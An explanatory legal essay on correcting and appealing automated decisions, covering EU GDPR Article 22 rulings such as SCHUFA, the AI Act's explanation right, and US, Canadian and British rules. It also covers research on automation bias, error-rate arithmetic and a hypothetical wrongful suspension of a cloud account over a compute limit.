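The Attorney-General's Department opened a public consultation on the framework for automated decisions in November 2024, covering safeguards before a system is introduced, notice to the people affected and independent oversight. A separate change to privacy law takes effect on 10 December 2026. Agencies and many companies will have to state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information their programs use to make, or substantially help make, decisions that significantly affect people. They must also describe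 the kinds of decisions, but they need not publish the formula. Amato could have learned from such a policy that Centrelink used tax records to calculate debts, but not that it had spread her café wages evenly across the year.

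## European rulings on automated credit scores

Australia's new privacy policies don't have to explain individual decisions, but the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people there a right to such an explanation. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) strengthened the right in two cases about credit scores. Both scores came from private companies, but the GDPR also binds most public authorities.

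### When software may decide alone

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The GDPR's own example is an automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may still let software decide alone in three situations:

- The automated decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
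- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights.
- The person has explicitly consented.

An organisation that relies on a contract or consent to make automated decisions must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU said that a law authorising such decisions must guarantee at least the same rights. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone objects. This matters for people who do not know there is anything to object to, as was the case for many of those accused through MiDAS in Michigan.

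The GDPR protects only human beings, so a company that received an automated fine could not rely on Article 22. Police work falls under a separate directive.

### A score that is itself a decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* is better known as *SCHUFA*, after the German credit bureau involved. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, which it called a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020, and she took the commissioner to court in Wiesbaden.

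The Wiesbaden court asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself a decision. The CJEU held that it was, if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The Wiesbaden court had found that a bank almost always refuses a consumer whose score is too low.

The judges were worried about a gap in the law that would leave OQ unable to get an explanation she had a right to. If the law treated only the bank as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the bank could not explain it because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates it.

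Under the ruling, the same credit score can be a decision when one bank follows it almost automatically and only information when another bank weighs it against other evidence. This is awkward for credit bureaus, which may not know how a bank uses their scores.

If a credit score counts as a decision, Article 22 prohibits it unless an exception applies. Germany had a statute on credit scores, but the Wiesbaden court doubted that it provided sufficient authorisation, because it regulated only the use of scores, not their production. The CJEU left that question for the Wiesbaden court to decide.

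SCHUFA had also argued that a court should check only whether the commissioner had handled the complaint properly. The CJEU held that the commissioner's decision is subject to "full judicial review", so the court examines the facts and the law for itself. This standard is much less deferential than American arbitrary-and-capricious review, although a regulator keeps some discretion over how to correct a violation.

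### What an explanation must contain

The second case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Yet CK's credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* reports that an Austrian court found the company had neither given her meaningful information about the logic of the decision nor properly justified withholding it. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, thought the company had already done enough, so she did not get the explanation and had to go to court again.

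The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to a person's data. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people could not understand either. The Court suggested that a company might instead tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

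Suppose a company starts everyone at 600 points, deducts 40 for each change of address in the past two years and 80 for each unpaid debt, and requires 500 to pass. CK has no debts, but the company has recorded three moves, which gives her 480. She could not learn from the formula alone that the company had recorded three moves. A useful explanation would include that fact and add that with two moves she would have scored 520 and passed. If she had moved only once, she could then prove the mistake.

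Explanations of this kind work less well for models with thousands of inputs. Many changes might have produced a pass, and the company can choose which one to mention. It might tell an applicant that a higher income would have helped but not that a different postcode would have helped too. The explanation would be true, but it would omit the factor the applicant most needs to know about if the software discriminates. The Court's requirement to explain the principles actually applied should rule this out, but an applicant would have trouble detecting the omission.

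Regulators have begun to punish companies that don't properly explain automated decisions. In 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company about €492,000 for automatically refusing credit cards to people with good credit and then not adequately explaining why.

### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet also relied on trade secrecy. The Court held that a company cannot decide for itself whether trade secrecy justifies withholding information. The company must give the allegedly secret information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the company's interest against the person's, as the law firm Arthur Cox (2025) explains. National law also cannot make a general rule excluding trade secrets from the right of access, as Austrian law had done.

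This resembles how American courts handle classified evidence. Under both approaches, the person most likely to notice an error may never see the material. A judge who read Idaho's Medicaid formula without the claimants' experts might well have missed the flaws they found. European courts could reduce the problem by appointing an independent expert or letting the claimant's expert see the formula under a duty of confidence.

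### Risk scores bought by an agency

Suppose a city buys software that rates how likely each welfare claimant is to commit fraud. If the city stops payments to nearly everyone with a high score, the score itself very probably counts as the decision under *SCHUFA*. If a high score only leads an official to ask for bank statements and assess those statements, the score probably does not count as the decision.

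The vendor's role determines who must explain a score. A vendor that decides for itself how to use people's data must explain the score, as SCHUFA must. Many vendors only process data on an agency's instructions, and in that case the agency must explain it. The agency could not refuse because the vendor keeps the formula secret, so it needs a right to that information in the purchase contract.

Governments, unlike private companies, can pass laws authorising automated decisions. Germany allows fully automated administrative decisions only where legislation provides for them and the official would have had no discretion. In 2018 France's Constitutional Council ruled that an agency may not base a decision solely on software that can revise its own rules without the agency's control. A French agency therefore cannot leave a decision entirely to a model that keeps changing as it learns.

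Even a specific law must comply with the rest of the GDPR, including the principle that data must be accurate. A European law that let an agency average people's wages as MiDAS did would probably violate that principle.

### The official who always agrees

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Cloisters, a barristers' chambers, writes in *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* that this word "has long been a concern". An agency might try to avoid the rule by having an official click "approve" on everything the software proposes.

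Europe's data protection authorities rejected that in guidelines they revised in 2018, under which a human review counts only if it is more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result and should consider all the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in April 2023, in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown their part was much more than symbolic.

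*SCHUFA* gives claimants a second argument. If an official draws strongly on the software's proposal, the proposal may itself be the decision, even though the official signs it later. An agency could object that the CJEU was concerned with a gap that arose because two companies were involved, whereas a single agency has all the information. In December 2023, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court nevertheless applied the reasoning to a single agency, the Austrian employment service, which wanted to use software to sort jobseekers by their chances of finding work. A lower court had allowed this because counsellors would make the final decision. The Supreme Administrative Court sent the case back so that the lower court could establish how heavily the counsellors would rely on the result.

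An agency can make its officials look more independent of its software than they are by reporting how often they depart from the software's result across all cases. Suppose the software flags 100 of 1,000 claimants as probable fraudsters. Officials refuse 95 of those 100, and they also refuse 180 of the other 900 for unrelated reasons, such as missing documents. They have departed from the software's result in 5 + 180 = 185 cases, or 18.5%, even though they refused 95% of the flagged claimants. The 95% is the relevant figure because the Wiesbaden court's finding concerned people with bad scores.

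Officials may often agree with the software because it is usually right, so a high rate of agreement does not prove that their review is meaningless. Better evidence would be how long they spend on each file, what information they can see, and whether they notice errors the agency has planted as a test. Claimants rarely have such evidence, but the GDPR requires the organisation to show that it complies, which helped the Uber drivers.

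Article 22 therefore still applies when a person merely signs an automated decision. It is uncertain whether it applies when officials, like Robodebt's staff, do some real work but rarely disagree with the automated result. A European court could reasonably treat their decisions as automated, but the CJEU has not ruled on a case like that.

### What a successful claimant gets

OQ and CK wanted information. A person who wins on Article 22 usually gets an explanation and a fresh decision involving a human, but the lender can still refuse the loan. Claimants can also seek compensation for harm, including distress, but they must prove the harm. The GDPR doesn't make an unlawful automated decision void, so whether a court cancels a welfare decision depends largely on national law.

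Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for violating people's rights under the GDPR. Each country may decide whether its public authorities can be fined. Germany exempts most of its authorities, so they risk less than SCHUFA does if they violate these rights.

### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act applies to organisations that use AI systems, unlike the Commission's powers over providers of general-purpose models. It lets people ask for a clear explanation of an AI system's role in a decision that affects them and of the decision's main elements. The decision must be based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those used for welfare benefits, credit, jobs, education and migration, and must have legal or similarly significant effects. The person must also consider that it harms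 their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Article 86 also covers decisions that are not solely automated, so it is useful where a human reviewer's involvement means Article 22 does not apply. But it gives people no right to a human review or to contest the result. It also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and governments may create exceptions by law.

The AI Act does not treat a program as AI if it only carries out rules that humans wrote, so Article 86 may not cover older software at all. MiDAS and Robodebt both used such rules, so their victims probably could not have relied on Article 86. The GDPR, by contrast, covers automated processing of any sort.

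The gap that *SCHUFA* closed could also reopen when a separate company produces the score. Article 86 requires an explanation from the organisation that uses the AI system and takes the decision. If Dun & Bradstreet runs the system and the phone operator takes the decision, each could say that the other owes the explanation. A court might solve this by treating the score itself as the decision, as in *SCHUFA*.

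Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendments of July 2026 postponed the main rules for these high-risk systems to December 2027, but Article 86 is in a different chapter, so one can argue that it already applies. One can also argue that it has no effect until the rules defining high-risk systems apply. Either way, the delay causes a practical problem, because few people will ask for an explanation of software they have not heard about. Article 26(11) requires organisations to tell people when they use such a system to make or help make decisions about them, and Digital Policy Alert lists this duty among those whose dates the amendments changed.

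### Proposals to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of a package of changes to data law. Its version would state when automated decisions are allowed instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The campaign network EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

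The governments in the Council of the EU, which must agree on the law with the European Parliament, mostly wanted to keep the prohibition. The Council's April note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), restored the existing structure but kept the Commission's looser idea of necessity in a recital, an introductory passage that guides courts but doesn't bind them as an article does. Its May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), added that a company choosing between equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one.

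This change would help banks and insurers much more than government agencies. A lender could automate its refusals without proving that it had no practical alternative, although applicants would keep their right to a human review. Agencies usually rely on a law, not a contract, and the drafts leave the exception for decisions authorized by law essentially as it is.

Proposed changes to the right of access to personal data, another part of the package, could matter more to people challenging an agency. CK's explanation depended on that right. The Commission wanted to let organisations refuse requests made for purposes other than data protection, which an agency might have used against a claimant preparing an appeal. The May draft would instead require the organisation to show that the requester had an abusive intention. But its examples of abuse include requests meant to burden public authorities,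 and an agency facing thousands of similar requests after a scandal might try to use that example.

The Council agreed its position on the package on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and its political groups still disagreed widely in early October, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026). Until the two institutions agree, the existing Article 22 remains in force.

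## Rules that require correction and appeal of automated government decisions

People in the EU can enforce Article 22 of the GDPR in court. The United States and Canada rely mainly on written instructions to their own agencies. Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but replaced it in February 2026 with a rule that allows more automation.

| | United States | Canada | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
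| Rule | Memorandum M-25-21 | Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 |
| Who must comply | Federal agencies | About 97 federal institutions | Public bodies and companies |
| Whom it protects | People and companies | People and companies | People only |
| Notice that software is involved | None | Before the decision | Yes |
| Reasons | None | How and why | Information about the decision |
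| Human review | "When appropriate" | A human decides the riskiest cases | On request |
| Appeal | "When appropriate" | Always some form of recourse | Right to contest |
| Who enforces it | The White House budget office | Treasury Board Secretariat | Data protection regulator and courts |

### The American memorandum

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, issued M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, in April 2025. It covers independent regulators as well as ordinary departments. It excludes national security systems, and intelligence agencies need not follow its safeguards.

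Those safeguards apply only to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on rights, safety or access to important services. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if an agency uses it to decide on benefits, detect fraud or enforce export controls. But neither the memorandum nor the EU's AI Act treats software that only follows human-written rules as AI, so a federal agency could run a system like Michigan's MiDAS without following the memorandum.

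An agency must test high-impact AI and assess its effects before using it, and someone in the agency who did not help develop the AI must review the assessment. People affected must have "timely human review and a chance to appeal any negative impacts, when appropriate". The memorandum does not explain when an appeal would be inappropriate. The 2024 memorandum it replaced required agencies to tell people that AI was involved, but the new one does not, and people who don't know AI was involved are unlikely to ask for a review.

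An agency can avoid the safeguards by running a small, temporary pilot. Its chief AI officer can also waive a safeguard by finding in writing that it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary.

Agencies have made little use of waivers so far. They can more easily decide that a system is not high-impact. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found 32 systems that agencies had downgraded between 2024 and 2025, including nine that the Justice Department used for law enforcement. In more than half the cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the earlier policy, said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased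 by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that asking whether the AI is part of the decision-making process would be much easier.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using their high-impact systems. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended every system that did not comply, while the Energy Department relabelled two systems as not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The State Department listed no appeal process for either of its remaining high-impact systems.

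Federal agencies listed 445 high-impact systems in the 2025 inventory. According to a count in AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, they reported an established appeal process for 16 and one in progress for 78, said 34 did not need one, and gave no answer for 317. A missing answer does not prove that there is no appeal, and many of these systems were not yet in use. The count may not reflect the safeguard information that the Department of Veterans Affairs filled in for its 90 deployed systems around the April deadline.

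Homeland Security did not publish its updated AI inventory until July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department reclassified a licence plate tracking tool as a pilot, although the tool had been operating since September 2025. The department also marked an appeal as "not applicable" for a new airport screening tool. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that a mistake by the screening tool could stop someone from travelling or lead to their detention.

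A newer Homeland Security directive lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses. Bowman complained in FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026) that these waivers have no expiry date. But the directive requires waivers to be consistent with government-wide policy, so M-25-21's annual recertification should still apply to high-impact systems. Only OMB could insist on recertification, because the memorandum gives the people affected no right to sue.

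### Canada's impact levels

Canada's directive uses a test much like the one Friedler prefers. It covers software that makes or supports an administrative decision at any stage, even if an official makes the final decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes programs that only summarise a file for an official, and simple rule-based programs that replace human judgement. The directive does not cover the tax agency, national security systems, or systems built before April 2020 that have not changed significantly since. It also excludes software that only applies a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age.

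The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to give notice in plain language before an automated decision and a meaningful explanation afterwards. The other duties depend on which of four impact levels a questionnaire assigns to the system. Software may decide alone at Levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. People must have a way to challenge the decision at every level.

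The scoring rules in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* can greatly affect how a department may use a system. For example, a benefits system that scores 88 of the 169 possible risk points, or 52%, falls in Level III, which starts at 51%. If the department earns at least 80% of the points for reducing risk, it can deduct 15% from the risk score. That lowers the score to 74.8 points, or 44%, which puts the system in Level II, where, unlike in Level III, the software may decide without a human.

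Under the tool's instructions, departments should also choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question. On a question about risk, a department that has not studied a danger can therefore get a lower score than one that has studied it and found it serious.

A department that cannot meet a requirement must ask a government-wide review board for an exception, which is stricter than letting the department's own AI officer grant one. The Treasury Board Secretariat oversees compliance, but its records appear to be incomplete. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* reports that officials drew on access-to-information requests and answers to parliamentary questions, as well as published assessments, for the country's first public register of AI systems, published in November 2025. The register covers far more than administrative decisions, so a system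 without an assessment is not necessarily breaking the rules.

Canadian courts have shown limited interest in how officials use software. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), a man refused a work permit complained that the immigration department had used the program Chinook to process his application. The Federal Court considered this irrelevant because an officer had made the decision, and it asked only whether the decision was reasonable and the procedure fair.

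### Britain's safeguards

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* is the only one of the three that gives people rights they can enforce directly in court. It applies to significant decisions with "no meaningful human involvement". The organisation must tell the person about the decision, let them respond to and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox described the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

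The old restrictions remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. They would normally cover decisions about a disability benefit but not about a debt calculated from income. A British government could therefore automate a scheme like Robodebt without special authority to leave out human officials. Its victims could ask for a human to look at their debts, but only after the software had decided.

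Ministers can also make regulations that define when human involvement is "meaningful", as Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act’s Reform Pillars* points out. A minister could use this power to close loopholes, or to remove the safeguards by declaring that a quick check by an official is enough. Parliament would have to approve the regulations.

The data protection regulator can impose large fines, but since 2022 it has mostly given public bodies reprimands. People can also sue for compensation. The new rules apply only to decisions made since 5 February 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how well organisations follow them. Since 19 June, organisations have also had to follow a statutory procedure for data protection complaints, according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*.

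Government departments are also supposed to publish descriptions of their important algorithms, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 such descriptions in January 2025.

### Citron's technological due process

Many of these requirements resemble proposals that Danielle Citron, an American law professor, made in *Technological Due Process* (2008). American law traditionally gives people a hearing when an agency decides their case, and lets the public comment when an agency makes a general rule. Citron argued that decisions made by software get neither protection. A programmer who misreads a regulation when turning it into code has in effect made a new rule without public comment, and the program then applies it to thousands of people without a hearing. In Colorado, programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system.

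Citron proposed several remedies:

- Every system should keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision.
- Hearing officers should learn about automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer too much, and should explain how far they relied on the software.
- Agencies should test their systems, publish the source code and consult the public before automating a new policy.
- Agencies should not automate decisions that require discretion.

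She also wanted judges applying *Mathews v. Eldridge* to weigh the cost of having an expert examine a program against the benefit to everyone affected by the same fault. Paying an expert $50,000 looks absurd in a dispute over $2,000, but if the fault affects 5,000 people, the examination costs $10 per person.

Later scholars have mostly accepted the audit trail but disagreed about publishing source code. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) argues that publishing code is neither necessary nor sufficient, because even experts may not be able to tell from the code how a program will behave. It proposes cryptographic methods that let an agency prove it applied the same rule to everyone without revealing the rule. Such proof would help detect favouritism, but it would not have helped Robodebt's victims, because the government applied the same unlawful method to all of them.

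In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq argued that people would be better off with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, because humans are often biased and hard to understand too. By contrast, Citron and Ryan Calo argued in *The Automated Administrative State* (2021) that better procedure may not be enough. They reasoned that courts and legislatures trust agencies because of their expertise, and that an agency loses that justification if it hands its judgement to software it cannot explain.

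Ben Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies may make a faulty system look acceptable. He wanted agencies to prove in advance that human oversight works.

### Whether reviewers notice mistakes

Experiments support much of Green's criticism. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 40 breast scans. Each scan came with a suggestion said to be from an AI, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of them wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced group's accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

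The European Commission's Joint Research Centre had 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. Some received fair recommendations, and others received ones that discriminated by gender. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) reports that participants were equally likely to follow either kind.

Civil servants may be less trusting than these results suggest. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. They found no sign that people followed an algorithm's advice more readily than the same advice from a human expert. The participants may still have trusted both sources too much and missed mistakes as a result.

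The most encouraging evidence comes from a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, where a technical fault caused the software to show staff some incorrect risk scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The staff could see other information about each family, so they did not have to rely on the score.

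Independent information probably explains part of the difference. The radiologists had only the scan, which the AI had supposedly read as well. An official needs more than an average, such as the payslips behind it, to notice that the average is wrong. Human review is therefore much more useful if the reviewer has evidence the software did not use, or hears from the person affected.

Human review also takes time. Spending 15 minutes on each of 100,000 decisions a year takes 25,000 hours, or about 15 full-time staff. A single official would have about a minute for each decision. An Agriculture Department official said staff cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

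### The errors nobody appeals

Even an excellent appeal process corrects only the errors that people bring to it. Suppose software makes 100,000 decisions a year and 4% are wrong. If 10% of the people wronged appeal and 80% of them win, the result is:

- people wronged: 100,000 × 0.04 = 4,000
- appeals: 4,000 × 0.10 = 400
- errors corrected: 400 × 0.80 = 320
- errors remaining: 4,000 − 320 = 3,680

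These rates are realistic. KFF, a health research organisation, studied private insurers that run plans for Medicare, the American health programme for older people. It found that in 2023, patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of the insurers' refusals to approve treatment in advance, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least partly.

The agency may also see 320 successful appeals in 100,000 decisions and conclude that its software is 99.7% accurate, when the true figure is 96%. Making appeals easier helps, but 2,400 errors would remain even if half of the people wronged appealed.

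An audit gives a better estimate of the error rate. If the agency checks 400 randomly chosen decisions against original evidence, such as payslips, it should find about 16 errors, a rate of 4 percent. The margin of error is about two percentage points, which is precise enough to show that the system has a serious problem. Checking 400 decisions takes no more work than hearing 400 appeals.

The agency can then reopen similar cases automatically. Suppose 2,400 of the 4,000 errors come from a single fault, such as averaging income. If the agency finds and corrects every decision with that fault, only the other 1,600 errors depend on individual appeals. Those appeals correct 128 of them, leaving 1,472 people with a wrong decision instead of 3,680. This requires the system to record which rule and data produced each decision, as Citron proposed.

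American courts can sometimes order an agency to reopen old cases. In *Bowen v. City of New York* (1986), the Social Security Administration had denied disability benefits to people with mental illnesses under an unlawful policy it had not disclosed. The Supreme Court upheld an order to reopen their claims, including those of people who had missed the deadline to sue because they could not have known about the policy. A hidden software fault could support a similar argument, but the Court relied on the agency's secrecy and might be less willing to excuse missed deadlines if the agency had made an innocent mistake.

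Audits and reopened cases do not stop the software from making new errors. In this example, its errors harm about 77 people a week, while appeals correct about six. M-25-21 requires agencies to stop using high-impact AI that does not meet its requirements, but it sets no maximum error rate. An agency could set one in advance, for instance by committing to suspend the system if an audit finds errors in more than 3% of decisions.

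Suspending the software can also do harm. If officials working without it would get 6% of decisions wrong, turning it off would lead to more errors, and these might be harder to correct because they would not share a cause. A good compromise is to let the software keep flagging cases but stop it from taking money or cutting off services until an official checks the evidence.

### A suspended cloud account

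An agency may have a better reason to let software act first if it is trying to prevent a dangerous AI model. Suppose a future statute lets an agency order cloud companies to suspend any unregistered customer that uses more than 3 × 10²⁴ computing operations in 90 days. The agency's software checks the companies' records and sends the orders automatically. One order suspends a nine-person developer, and the notice says only that the firm exceeded the limit, without mentioning an appeal.

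The firm had reserved 400 chips, each able to perform at most 10¹⁵ operations per second. There are about 7.8 million seconds in 90 days, so the software calculated:

- assumed use: 400 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁴ operations
- actual use, at 35% of full speed: 3.1 × 10²⁴ × 0.35 ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations

The firm was actually well below the limit. The software had counted every chip as running at full speed all the time, using an assumption in place of evidence, as Robodebt did.

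The three sets of rules would give the firm little help. M-25-21 would not apply, because software that only follows rules set by humans does not count as AI. The British act protects only individuals. Canada's directive covers businesses but not the simple application of a legal limit. The firm could argue that the directive does apply, because someone used judgement in deciding to treat a reserved chip as one running at full speed.

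A fair procedure would start with a better notice, sent with the suspension. The notice would include the limit, the number of chips, the assumed speed, the period and instructions for replying. The firm could then find the mistake in minutes.

An official with authority to lift the suspension should review the case within a day. The official needs access to the cloud company's usage logs, because checking the software's arithmetic would only confirm its result. OMB accepts in a footnote to M-25-21 that an automatic safety mechanism may have to act before a human can approve the action, but it still expects agencies to decide who will oversee the mechanism.

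If the logs take a few days to arrive, the official can restore part of the firm's access in the meantime. At full speed, 100 chips would perform about 8.6 × 10²² operations in ten days, or 3% of the limit. Restoring access to that many chips would let the firm keep serving its customers with little added risk. The right decision might be different if the agency also had evidence that the firm was helping someone build a weapon.

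Once the logs show the actual use, the agency should correct the firm's record, or the software may suspend the firm again the next morning. The agency should also correct the formula and recheck every other suspended customer. Within about ten days, it should issue a signed decision that explains what the logs showed and responds to the firm's arguments. If the agency still refuses to restore access, a court will have the agency's reasons to review.

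The US Constitution probably requires some opportunity for correction and appeal even if the statute does not. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Supreme Court held that New York could suspend a horse trainer without a prior hearing after one of his horses failed a drug test, but that he was entitled to a prompt hearing afterwards. However, in *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Court accepted a law under which a suspended bank official might wait 90 days for a decision, and a small developer could go out of business in that time.

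### When the statute gives no appeal

Judicial review can be available even when a statute does not mention appeals. In the United States, the developer could sue under the APA because the suspension is complete and has immediate legal consequences. An agency cannot easily avoid review by inviting the firm to discuss the matter. In *Sackett v. EPA* (2012), the Supreme Court held that landowners could challenge an order about wetlands even though the agency had offered to discuss it informally.

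Without an internal appeal, the developer may get to court sooner. Under *Darby v. Cisneros* (1993), a claimant suing under the APA must first use an agency's internal appeal only if a statute or rule requires it. The developer can still ask the agency to reconsider, and should send its usage logs so they become part of the record. But a court may treat the decision as not yet final while a formal request for reconsideration is pending, so an informal letter may be safer.

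The developer would also ask the judge for a stay. It has a good argument on the merits, because the agency gave only a number as its reason and apparently never considered how fast the chips ran. If the record contains only the software's output, the judge could cancel the suspension or tell the agency to explain the decision. The developer should ask for temporary access in either case, since an explanation might take weeks.

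If the agency did not follow one of its published procedures, the developer can rely on *Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954), which requires agencies to obey their own regulations. This argument is weaker for internal instructions such as M-25-21, because courts often treat them as staff-management rules that give outsiders no rights.

If the statute expressly forbids review, as export-control law mostly does, the developer would need a constitutional claim, such as the denial of a prompt hearing. The developer could hardly argue that the agency acted entirely outside its powers, because the agency has the power to suspend accounts and a mistake in counting operations is an ordinary error in using that power.

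British and Canadian courts can also review decisions that carry no statutory right of appeal. A claimant must act promptly in England, normally within three months, and within 30 days in Canada's Federal Court.

Money is also an obstacle for a nine-person firm. Under the Equal Access to Justice Act, an American business with no more than 500 employees and a net worth of up to $7 million can recover legal fees if it wins and the government's position was not substantially justified. But it has to pay its lawyers first, and the APA does not let it recover income lost during the suspension. Suing the cloud provider would probably not help, because cloud contracts usually let the provider suspend a customer on government orders.
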